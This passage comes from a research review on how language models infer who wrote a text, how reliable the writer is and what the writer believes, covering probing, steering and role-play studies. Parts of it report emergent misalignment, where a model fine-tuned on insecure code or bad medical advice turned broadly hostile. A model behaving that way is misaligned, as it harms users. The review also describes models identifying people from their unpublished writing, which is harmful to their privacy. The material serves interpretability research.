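His longer texts are better evidence for style. He shortened one of them, a 500-word piece on the philosophy of science, from the end until the model stopped identifying him. When he removed one awkwardly phrased sentence about his own anxieties, the score fell from 6 out of 12 to 0. The sample is tiny and he tested only himself, but he had written the texts after the model's training data ended and had not published them.

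The journalist Kelsey Piper describes a similar experience in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of her unpublished writing. It failed to identify friends of hers who publish little, but for one of them it guessed two other people from the same private chat group. Piper found that the reasons models gave for naming her were often nonsense, so a model's explanation is weak evidence of which features of the text it used.

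A wrong answer or a refusal is also hard to interpret. The LessWrong post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Opus 4.8 refused such requests much more often than Opus 4.7 and never named the poster, whom Opus 4.7 had sometimes identified. Commenters disagreed about whether the model had lost the ability or had learned in training not to use it. Whether a model answers can also depend on how it is accessed. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they queried the model directly.

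### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Writers of the same age, profession and prose style can differ in how often they are right. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for a model to learn this difference from text that nobody has labelled as true or false. The model can't just copy one writer, because no writer is right about everything. The paper suggests that reliable writers resemble one another, and that a model can learn to recognise them as a group. They may, for example, write more formally or agree on certain facts.

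They describe this in two steps. A group of writers has shared features λ. Each writer belongs to a group and has parameters θ, which cover the writer's beliefs and style. The writer then produces a statement x:

- θ ~ p_agent(· | λ)
- x ~ p_text(· | θ)

Joshi and colleagues call λ a persona, meaning a kind of writer and not the voice a model is using. They claim that a model infers from the context whether the writer is the truthful kind, represents this in its activations, and continues the text accordingly. They add that this is possible only if truthful writers in the training data have features in common.

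Their first test used Alpaca, a small chat model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They saved Alpaca's activations as it read each question, before it began to answer. A second model then judged whether the answer was truthful. They trained a linear probe on half of the questions to predict this verdict from the activations alone.

On the other half, the probe beat chance, with an F1 score of about 65% at the best layer. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) A probe on the opening instruction, which was the same for every question, did no better than chance. Performance improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. The probe also beat chance in five of the six largest topic categories, so it wasn't relying only on the topic.

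Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Someone who asks "Why do bulls hate the colour red?" (an invented example) probably believes that they do. If Alpaca writes as such a person would, it will give a false answer. But Alpaca might also answer wrongly because it never learned the right answer, and its activations might reflect the question's difficulty. The experiment can't show whether the probe detected an inference that the writer is unreliable or a sign of the model's own ignorance.

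Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of answers that the judge model rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on the same amount of ordinary question-and-answer data didn't raise it, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training moved the model towards a truthful persona it already had.

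Part of the gain may come simply from learning to deny things, since, as they point out, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the evidence that unreliability spreads to new topics is stronger than the evidence that reliability does.

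### Agents who do arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the shared features matter by creating a synthetic dataset in which they could add or remove those features. The texts are equations, each labelled with the agent who wrote it. Every operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, an agent who applies it to 3 and 2 writes 5 when right and 1 when wrong.

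In one dataset, agents A and B form a truthful group. They use the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, while agents C and D use it at most 20% of the time. In the other dataset, each of the four agents is right about a different set of operators, so the true answers still appear in the data but no agent is reliable in general.

The researchers trained a small transformer on each dataset. They then trained probes on the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the network's answer would be true, using half of the operators for training and the other half for testing. The probes scored higher when the data contained a truthful group, whether there were 8 operators or 20. Without one, their scores varied much more from run to run.

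Another experiment, with seven agents, A to G, comes closer to testing an inference about belief. In the network's data, agents D to G used three operators but never a fourth. G was usually right about the three, and D was usually wrong. When A and B formed a truthful group, the network tended to predict the true answer for G on the fourth operator and the false one for D. When A and B didn't form such a group, it tended to predict the false answer for G, because the training agent most like G was wrong about that operator.

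So the network attributed to G an answer that G had never written, something that couldn't be tested with Andreas's encyclopedia. But it did this by treating G as a typical member of a group, so it would have been wrong if G had been an exception.

Joshi and colleagues also infer that the network computes both the true answer and the false one, then selects one to suit the agent. At the equals sign, one set of probes recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the agent, and another recovered the false answer with 79% to 96%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse. If they are right, a model could write as a mistaken person without losing the correct answer, but their evidence comes from probes and not from an intervention.

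They acknowledge that real text is harder in several ways. Every equation came with the agent's label, so the network never had to infer who was writing. The true and false answers were equally easy to compute, and the truthful agents, unlike real experts, agreed about almost everything.

### Learning more from reliable sources

During training, a model could also learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with invented names. Some training texts defined a name, for example by stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and each definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Only the definitions with one particular tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data.

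In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags but no questions and answers, then asked it about the new names. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were correct. It had learned to take in more from text with that tag. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

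A web page's address may give a model some indication of its reliability, which pages aren't labelled for. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each document's address before its text during most of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as one trained normally, despite using a third less data. After training, adding an invented address that suggested a quiz site improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions. These results fit the idea that models learn what to expect from a kind of source, although an address also indicates topic and format.

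In both experiments, the same marker covers everything a source writes, so it can't distinguish a newspaper's accurate article about an election from an inaccurate one about a vaccine in the same issue.

### Chess ratings

Ability is easier to measure in chess than in prose, because online players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against other players. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of real games. The records listed the moves but not the ratings, so the players' strength was a latent variable that the models could infer only from the moves.

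Karvonen trained linear probes to tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050, and they were right about 90% of the time. He then subtracted the average activations for weak players from those for strong players to get a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the network's activations raised its win rate against a chess program by a factor of up to 2.6, and subtracting it made the network play worse.

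The largest improvement came in games that began with random moves. The network normally plays badly after such an opening, perhaps because the moves look like those of poor players and it continues to play at that level. If it simply couldn't handle strange positions, adding a direction for skill should not have helped so much. Chess is therefore the strongest case here for the causal claim.

A network can also play chess better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. They attribute this to players making different mistakes, so that the most probable move is often better than the one any single player would have made. A model's best guess at a weak player's next move can therefore be a fairly good move, so the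 model's playing strength is a poor guide to how strong it has inferred the player to be.

A rating also summarises results over many games and leaves out what a player specifically knows. Two players rated 1500 may know quite different openings, but Karvonen's probe would not distinguish between them.

### Buggy code

Programmers also differ in skill, and the quality of an early code model's output varied with the skill shown in its prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex programming problems preceded by example functions. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, even when it was told to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models. Larger models are better at writing correct code, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the wider gap. They may also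 be better at noticing the bugs in the examples, and therefore predict more buggy code.

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put a potential bug inside the function that the model had to finish. A single suspicious change, such as a reversed operator, cut one model's success rate by more than half. This is weaker evidence that models infer something about the writer, because a function that starts wrongly is harder to complete correctly no matter who wrote it.

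More recent work suggests that models also link bad code to the writer's intentions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but it suggested bad intentions only when the user had not asked for insecure code.

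### Recognising a writer and reproducing one

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry and also believed that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and help to treat cancer. Suppose a model reads an unsigned letter by him about chemical bonds and infers that the writer is an outstanding chemist. It should then predict that the writer is right about chemistry, but it will probably get his views on vitamin C wrong. If it recognises the writer as Pauling, it can draw on what he published about vitamins. A model can recognise only writers with a public record, however, and none of the naming tests measured whether a model used its guess to predict anything the person believed.

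Imitation comes closer to such a test, because the model has to produce something the person might have written. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*, gave models a few writing samples from each of more than 400 ordinary writers and asked for new text in the same style. They checked the results with programs that attribute texts to authors and compare styles. The models imitated writers reasonably well in news articles and emails, which follow strong conventions, but poorly in blogs and forum posts, where people write more freely.

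In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) looked at personality instead of style. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model five of a person's posts and had it answer questions about everyday situations. They then used a classifier trained on human writing to predict the person's Myers-Briggs personality type from the model's answers. The classifier scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.53 when the model had seen no posts.

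Cho and Cheong also fitted a set of input vectors to each person's posts without changing the model, and the score rose to 0.75. So the model could express more of a person's character than it did after reading a few posts. The gains were small on two other collections of writing, so it is unclear how far this result extends.

Desai and colleagues compared how well Opus 5.5 recognizes writers with how well it imitates them. They gave the model the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, asked it to write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written those comments. For 166 accounts, the model had rated the username as familiar and had also identified the user from real comments. It attributed at least one of its imitations to the user it had imitated for 74 of these accounts (45%). For another 219 accounts, the model had rated the username as familiar but had failed to identify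 the user from real comments. It attributed at least one imitation correctly for only 9 of these (4%).

The ability to recognise a user is clearly helpful for imitating them, but Opus 5.5 could recognise more than twice as many users as it could imitate well enough to attribute the result to them. Even the successful imitations might not convince a human reader, and they might rely on a favourite topic or phrase while getting the user's opinions wrong.

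## How models represent the beliefs of different people internally

To test whether a network represents someone's belief internally, researchers need cases where that person is wrong, just as they do when they test a model's output. If Ann correctly believes that a cup is full, activations that represent only the state of the cup will pass any test for her belief. Researchers therefore use pairs of stories in which a character's belief differs from the facts, and they train a separate probe for each viewpoint before they intervene on the activations.

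### The contents of a beaker

An early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), did not make this separation. It looked for representations of objects' states in two transformers, BART and T5. In one of its datasets, each text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. After an instruction to drain the first beaker, the text does not say that the beaker is empty, but a sensible next instruction will not use it.

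The researchers trained a linear probe to read a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that first mentioned that beaker. BART and T5 process the whole input at once, so these activations can reflect later events. On T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for always guessing that nothing had changed. It was right about every beaker in only 14% of texts.

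The researchers then intervened by combining activations from two texts, one that empties the first beaker and one that empties the second. The combined activations did not come from any real text, but they should represent both beakers as empty. About 75% of the instructions that T5 generated from them were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% when it used activations from either text alone.

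Andreas later cited this work as evidence that models represent beliefs. But in these texts, the writer of the instructions should always be right about what each beaker contains. The probe's labels describe only the beakers' actual contents, so its success can't show that the model represents the writer's beliefs separately from those contents. Showing that would require a writer with a false belief, such as one who keeps giving instructions to pour from a beaker that somebody has secretly emptied.

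### Noor and the milk pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM, a dataset built from templates, in which a character can hold a false belief. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four cases:

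| Version | Statement | Does Noor believe it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| Noor misses the swap | Oat milk | Yes | No |

Take the last row. The model processes the story and the statement, without any question about Noor. At the final token, the researchers record the output of one *attention head*, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. This output is a list of numbers, x. The probe for Noor's viewpoint has learned a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, and it computes

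p(Noor believes the statement) = σ(w·x + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If w·x + b comes to 1.5, to use an invented figure, the probability is 0.82. Another probe, with its own weights, reads the same activations from the viewpoint of an *oracle*, an observer who knows everything in the story. If its sum is −2, it gives the statement a probability of 0.12. Together, the two readings say that Noor believes something false.

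Noor believes a different one of the two statements in each version, so neither the words "does not see" alone nor the name of the milk alone is enough to predict her belief. A linear probe can't work out her belief from separate signals for what she saw and for the milk, so the network must have combined them already. But large networks compute many combinations of their inputs and may not use all of them.

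The oracle's view is easier for a probe to read. The almond-milk statement is true in both versions, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the statement names the replacement milk, without any information about what Noor saw.

### Probe readings in Mistral-7B

Zhu and colleagues trained these probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters. Probes on many heads accurately predicted the oracle's view, especially in the middle layers. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on the protagonist's view, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on stories the probes weren't trained on. For some heads, a probe could also distinguish all four combinations of the two views.

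The labels only support the claim that the activations carry information about what is true in the story, although the researchers describe the oracle reading as the model's own belief. It would take different tests to show whether a model has an internal signal for truth and whose view that signal follows.

Next, they changed the outputs of the most informative heads while the model answered multiple-choice questions about the characters' beliefs. They tried shifting the outputs in several directions, including one that made the joint probe more likely to output "the protagonist believes this, but it is false". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, a story counts as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly.

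| Model and direction added | Protagonist sees the change | Protagonist misses it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards "the protagonist believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, joint direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, joint direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

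The right answer differs between the two versions, so a model can't raise its score in the last column just by favouring the original state of affairs. Mistral's rise from 31% to 58% is therefore good evidence that the joint direction affects how it uses information about what the protagonist saw. DeepSeek-7B-Chat gained 27 points on false beliefs, but its score in the last column barely changed. Its answers seem to have shifted towards the outdated belief whether or not the character still held it.

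The direction from the protagonist probe had no useful effect on its own, even though that probe could decode the protagonist's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the oracle's view may have overpowered it.

The researchers also applied the joint direction, which they had found with belief questions, to other tasks. On questions about what the protagonist would do next, the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions rose from 26% to 33%. When the task was to infer a belief from an action, that share rose from 16% to 22%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. DeepSeek improved only on the action questions. The direction seems to capture something the tasks share, but it does not control belief cleanly.

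### Model size, training and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran similar probes on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They probed the vector that each layer passes to the next, instead of the output of single attention heads. Even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, the probes read the oracle's view with 95% accuracy. That fits the suspicion that a shallow cue is enough to predict the oracle label.

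The protagonist's view was harder to read. Probe accuracy generally rose with model size, to about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The researchers think Llama-2 did better because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Further training as an assistant raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version. Much of what a probe finds in a small chat model may therefore come from the model's training as an assistant, not from text prediction alone.

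A probe on the largest model has 16,385 adjustable numbers, which might let it memorise its training stories. Bortoletto and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the labels at random, and the probes then scored no better than chance. They also compressed the activations to their main components, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. These controls make it unlikely that the probe's size explains its success. They can't rule out that the probe relies on wording that correlates with the labels, because shuffling the labels removes that correlation too.

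The readings also depended on the prompt's wording. Ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy on the protagonist's view, as did an irrelevant statement from another story. Saying that the statement referred to the end of the story did not help, although the researchers had expected it to. Accuracy rose when the story spelled out the protagonist's initial belief. Readings of the oracle's view stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. None of these changes altered what Noor had seen, so they should not have affected a stable record of her belief.

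Bortoletto and colleagues also computed a steering vector, the average difference between a model's activations for desired and undesired completions of a story. Adding it to the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model raised the share of stories it got right in both versions from 47% to 91%. A fixed preference for the old or the new state of affairs could not produce this gain. But the vector might make the model better at choosing correct answers in general, so the gain is weaker evidence that the vector controls belief in particular.

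### How a model looks up what a character knows

A probe can show that information is present without showing how the model produced it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers ask what Carla believes the cup contains. According to their account, the model finds the answer in four steps:

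1. **Marking order.** The model gives each character, object and drink a mark for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer each get a mark for "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee each get one for "second". Prakash and colleagues call these marks *ordering IDs*.
2. **Binding.** The model copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where it also stores coffee's own mark. The character, object and drink are now bound together in one place.
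3. **Finding the right drink.** When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention compares them with the marks stored at each drink, finds the match at "coffee", and brings back the mark for "second drink".
4. **Retrieving the word.** The model uses that mark to look back at the second drink again, and this time it brings back the word "coffee".

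Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a *lookback*. Lookbacks suit a model that must process the story before the question, because it can store labelled information and retrieve the relevant parts once the question appears.

They tested the last step with activation patching. They wrote a variant in which Carla's sentence comes first and her cup contains tea, then copied the activations at the prompt's last token from this variant into a run on the original story. Copying from layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The best explanation is that the middle layers represent the answer as "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. A learned association between Carla and a particular drink would not predict this.

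In the basic story, neither character sees what the other does, so the correct answer to what Bob believes about Carla's cup is "unknown". If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". To find out how the added sentence has this effect, the researchers took activations from a story in which Bob can observe Carla and copied them into a story in which he can't.

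Copying only the activations at the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Copying only those at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were copied. A lookback would produce this pattern, because the model has to match a label at the sentence with a label at the question. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine what information this lookback retrieves, but their results are consistent with it retrieving the mark for the character whom Bob observes.

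The researchers ran the patching tests on 80 examples that the model had already answered correctly, so the results help explain its successes but not its errors. In the basic template, nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so a character can lack information but can't hold a false belief. The researchers report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, where characters such as Noor can hold false beliefs.

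### Separating belief from fact

The four steps account for which drink goes with Carla, but not for what marks it as something she believes. Steele, Wen and Han studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the facts.

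The researchers used questions about belief to find a small set of directions in the activations that controlled which colour the model named. Changing these directions affected answers about reality 87% to 95% as much as it affected answers about belief. This part of the activations, which they call a *value slot*, seems to hold a colour without recording whether it is Anna's belief or the truth.

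A different set of directions, at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered with the cup's real colour or the colour Anna believed it was. The researchers copied the activations along these directions from a text about another character's belief, with a different kind of object and a third colour. The model then switched from the real colour to the one Anna believed, and never named the third colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the directions for belief reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

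The same study shows that a probe can mislead by finding real information that does not control the model's answer. In one model, a linear probe at the colour word classified the colour as a belief or a fact with perfect accuracy. But the directions in the activations at that word that controlled the answer did not distinguish between the two.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. It compares fine-tuned models with an ideal assistant that updates its beliefs after each round of feedback. A model's behaviour matched the ideal assistant's choices more closely when a probe could read those choices more accurately from the model's activations. The closeness of the match was not significantly related to how accurately a probe could read the ideal assistant's beliefs.

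Steele, Wen and Han tested models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on short, artificial sentences. When the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, changing what the character saw changed the answer about 99% of the time, but when the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character saw almost never changed the answer. A probe that works on stated beliefs may therefore miss the inference step, which matters here because readers usually have to infer an author's beliefs.

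### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a base model, Gemma-2-2B, write ordinary text while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, which slightly changed its choice of words. The active direction was a hidden state that the text never stated. At each token, it had a 95% chance of staying the same, and otherwise it switched to one of the two neighbouring directions on a ring.

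Jerpelea then trained a small transformer, the student, on about 102 million tokens of this text, without access to the hidden states. For comparison, he calculated the probabilities that an ideal observer with full knowledge of how he had produced the text would assign to the eight states after each token.

A linear probe on the student's activations recovered these probabilities with an R² of 0.49. It also identified the current state correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess. Another student was trained on text with the same eight states, but in which the state could jump to any other instead of to a neighbour. On the original text, the R² for this student was 0.41. Most of the probe's success therefore depends only on the network having learned how each state affects the words, and a smaller part on it having learned which state tends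 to follow which.

Like an author's unspoken belief, the hidden state affects the words without appearing among them. But it has no content, so it can't be true or false, and it changes about every 20 tokens, whereas an author's beliefs usually last for the whole text. Jerpelea's result extends the earlier work on belief states to more natural text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) proposes that large pretrained models also track the hidden state of an unfamiliar process that they see only in the prompt.

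### From characters to authors

None of these studies probes for the beliefs of an author whom the text does not mention. Noor, Bob and Anna are characters, and the text states what they saw or believe. A model can answer questions about Bob by finding the sentence that says he can observe Carla. An author's beliefs may affect only which details the author includes or takes for granted, so there may be no sentence about the author for the model to find. Andreas's probe did identify unnamed authors, but only by type, and each type had a fixed set of beliefs.

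The probes for Noor's belief also depend on a statement at the end of the prompt about the milk. The model may compute what she believes about the pitcher only when that statement makes it relevant. Lookbacks make this more plausible, since they retrieve information when a question requires it. A probe that reads the middle of an ordinary essay could therefore fail to find a belief that the model would compute only a paragraph later, when it affected the next word.

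A direct test would need texts by people whose beliefs researchers already knew from another source, such as a survey. Suppose two gardeners keep diaries about frost and soil. Only one believes in planting by the phases of the moon, and neither has mentioned the moon yet. The probe would have to identify believers from diaries it had not seen in training, even when they write like sceptics. If researchers then changed the model's representation of the sceptic's belief, the model should continue the sceptic's diary with sowing dates that follow the moon, while keeping the gardener's views on frost and soil the same.

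## Whether a model's internal signal of truth follows the speaker

A chat model writing as Aristotle will state that the Sun circles the Earth, although it will say the Earth circles the Sun when it has no role. Researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, so they can check whether this internal signal changes with the role.

When a model writes as Aristotle, its internal signal of truth could follow the speaker, so that a probe would classify "The Sun circles the Earth" as true and "The Earth circles the Sun" as false. The signal could also keep tracking the facts, so that the role changes only the model's words. Or the model could represent the facts and Aristotle's views separately and use whichever the text requires. Earlier results make separate representation plausible. Probes could decode both the true and the false answer in Joshi and colleagues'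 arithmetic experiment, and both Noor's view and the oracle's in the story of the milk pitcher.

### Training a truth probe

To build a truth probe, researchers collect short statements that are plainly true or plainly false, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". They run the model on each one and save the activations x, usually at the last token. The simplest method, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark popularised, subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

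θ = mean(x for true statements) − mean(x for false statements)

A new statement's score is θ·x, which is higher the further its activations lie in the "true" direction. Many studies instead find the direction by logistic regression, the kind of probe that gave a probability for Noor's belief.

The training statements have no particular speaker. "Lyon is in France" is true, most people believe it, and an assistant would normally assert it. A direction that separates such statements from false ones could correspond to any of these properties, and the training data can't show which.

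### Alice's opinion of a review

Some methods do without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to discover what a model knows without telling the probe which statements are true. It takes a statement and its opposite, with activations x⁺ and x⁻, and looks for a probe p that minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability of one half.

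Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tried CCS and similar methods on paired statements that a review is positive and that it is negative. When they added a character's opinion to the prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive," the probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. On a dataset about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned Alice's opinion, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

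This can happen because the formula gives zero loss to a perfect probe for any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair. For example, if Alice thinks the review is positive, a probe for her opinion gives "positive" a probability of 1 and "negative" a probability of 0. Its loss is zero, the same as for a perfect probe of the review's sentiment.

The experiment shows that a probe intended to find a model's knowledge can find a character's opinion instead. It doesn't show that the model had come to share Alice's opinion. The prompt stated her view outright, which made it easy to find in the activations, and the sentiment of the review may also have been there, in a direction that the method didn't select.

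### How earlier sentences move the signal

Probes trained with labels also respond to the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with pairs of related sentences. In one dataset of school science questions, the premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. They precede the conclusion that New York has its shortest period of daylight in June, which must therefore be false.

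One probe for Llama2-7b was trained on conclusions without any premises. It gave these conclusions an average probability of being true of about 0.50 when they appeared alone. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. The signal therefore depends on the preceding text, as it would have to if it followed a speaker.

The probe's reading also shifted in response to text that should have made no difference. Replacing the premises with random characters shifted it about as far, on average, as the real premises did, and unrelated premises shifted it nearly as far. Training the probe on text that included premises reduced these unwarranted shifts to a little over half the size of the shift from real premises. A change in a probe's reading under a new prompt is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model has adopted a new view.

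Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises as incorrect. A model could follow the label, or ignore it and use its own estimate of whether the premise is true. In its later layers, the version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to the label than the base model was. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own estimate.

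Finally, they intervened on Llama2-13b by moving the activations for the premises towards "false". The probability that a conclusion was true, as measured by the probe, fell by up to about ten percentage points for conclusions that followed from those premises and rose for conclusions that the premises contradicted. Because they measured this with the probe, the result shows that the signal for one sentence affects the signal for the next, but not that it affects what the model writes. They deliberately avoided texts about particular people, so they didn't test whose view the signal represented.

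### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested personas whose beliefs are fairly well documented. Ten were historical figures, including Thucydides, Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they used a language model to generate 120 statements of several kinds. These are examples for Darwin in 1882:

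| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift across the Earth. |

The aether was a substance that physicists once thought filled all of space. The researchers mainly compare the two kinds of false statement, *era-believed* and *era-false*. They matched the two by topic, so a signal that tracks only the facts should be the same for both, whatever persona the model adopts.

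They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the central tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They changed the models in five ways:

- A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) described the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt gave biographical facts in the first person, without naming the character.
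- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training first taught the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It then trained the model on descriptions of itself written in character.
- For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that Betley and colleagues had found after training on insecure code. Here the main training data was bad medical advice, and there was no historical character.

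Llama identified itself as the character in 100% of answers under the system prompt, 98% after persona fine-tuning, and only 50% with 32 biographical facts. A weak effect from the biographical facts could therefore mean that the model often had not adopted the persona.

### Two measures of movement

The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and reported their results in two ways. One is the *protection gap*, which is the change in the probe's score for era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones. It uses raw scores, which have no fixed range. At the researchers' preferred layer for Llama, the gap was +0.86 under the system prompt, +0.93 after persona fine-tuning, +0.56 after Open Character Training and +0.46 with 32 biographical facts. It was positive for all 15 personas under the system prompt and persona fine-tuning.

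The gap can be positive even when the system prompt makes the persona's false beliefs look less true. At an earlier layer, the prompt lowered the average score of era-believed statements by 0.91 and of era-false statements by 1.88, which leaves a gap of 0.97. Scores for simple facts that hold in every era fell further, by 2.38.

*Lift* measures how far statements moved towards "true" on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Persona fine-tuning lifted era-believed statements by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. On Llama, era-believed statements ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements true both then and now. Emergent misalignment lifted a set of false statements by 0.28 on Llama and 0.15 on Qwen.

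The comparison makes it less likely that persona fine-tuning had little effect only because the probe could not detect a change. But the two figures are averages over different statements. The 0.28 covers two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, which changed more than any of the other eleven. Conspiracy theories rose by 0.16 and ordinary factual errors by 0.01. The 0.05 for persona fine-tuning covers everything the personas were supposed to believe.

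Open Character Training fell in between. The paper reports 0.12 and 0.20 for two layers of Llama, but these are not simple lifts, because the change in era-false statements has been subtracted from them. On the same scale, with probes retrained on each fine-tuned model, persona fine-tuning gave −0.03 at the later layer. The raw gap of +0.93 had therefore disappeared under a different probe and scale.

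If the signal fully followed Darwin's beliefs, it should also mark continental drift as false. Prompting, biographical facts and persona fine-tuning did not significantly lower the signal for truths the characters would have rejected, compared with truths they would have accepted. Open Character Training did lower it on Llama, but only when the researchers retrained the probe. That model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This comparison between true statements is less reliable than the one between false statements because the topics were not matched.

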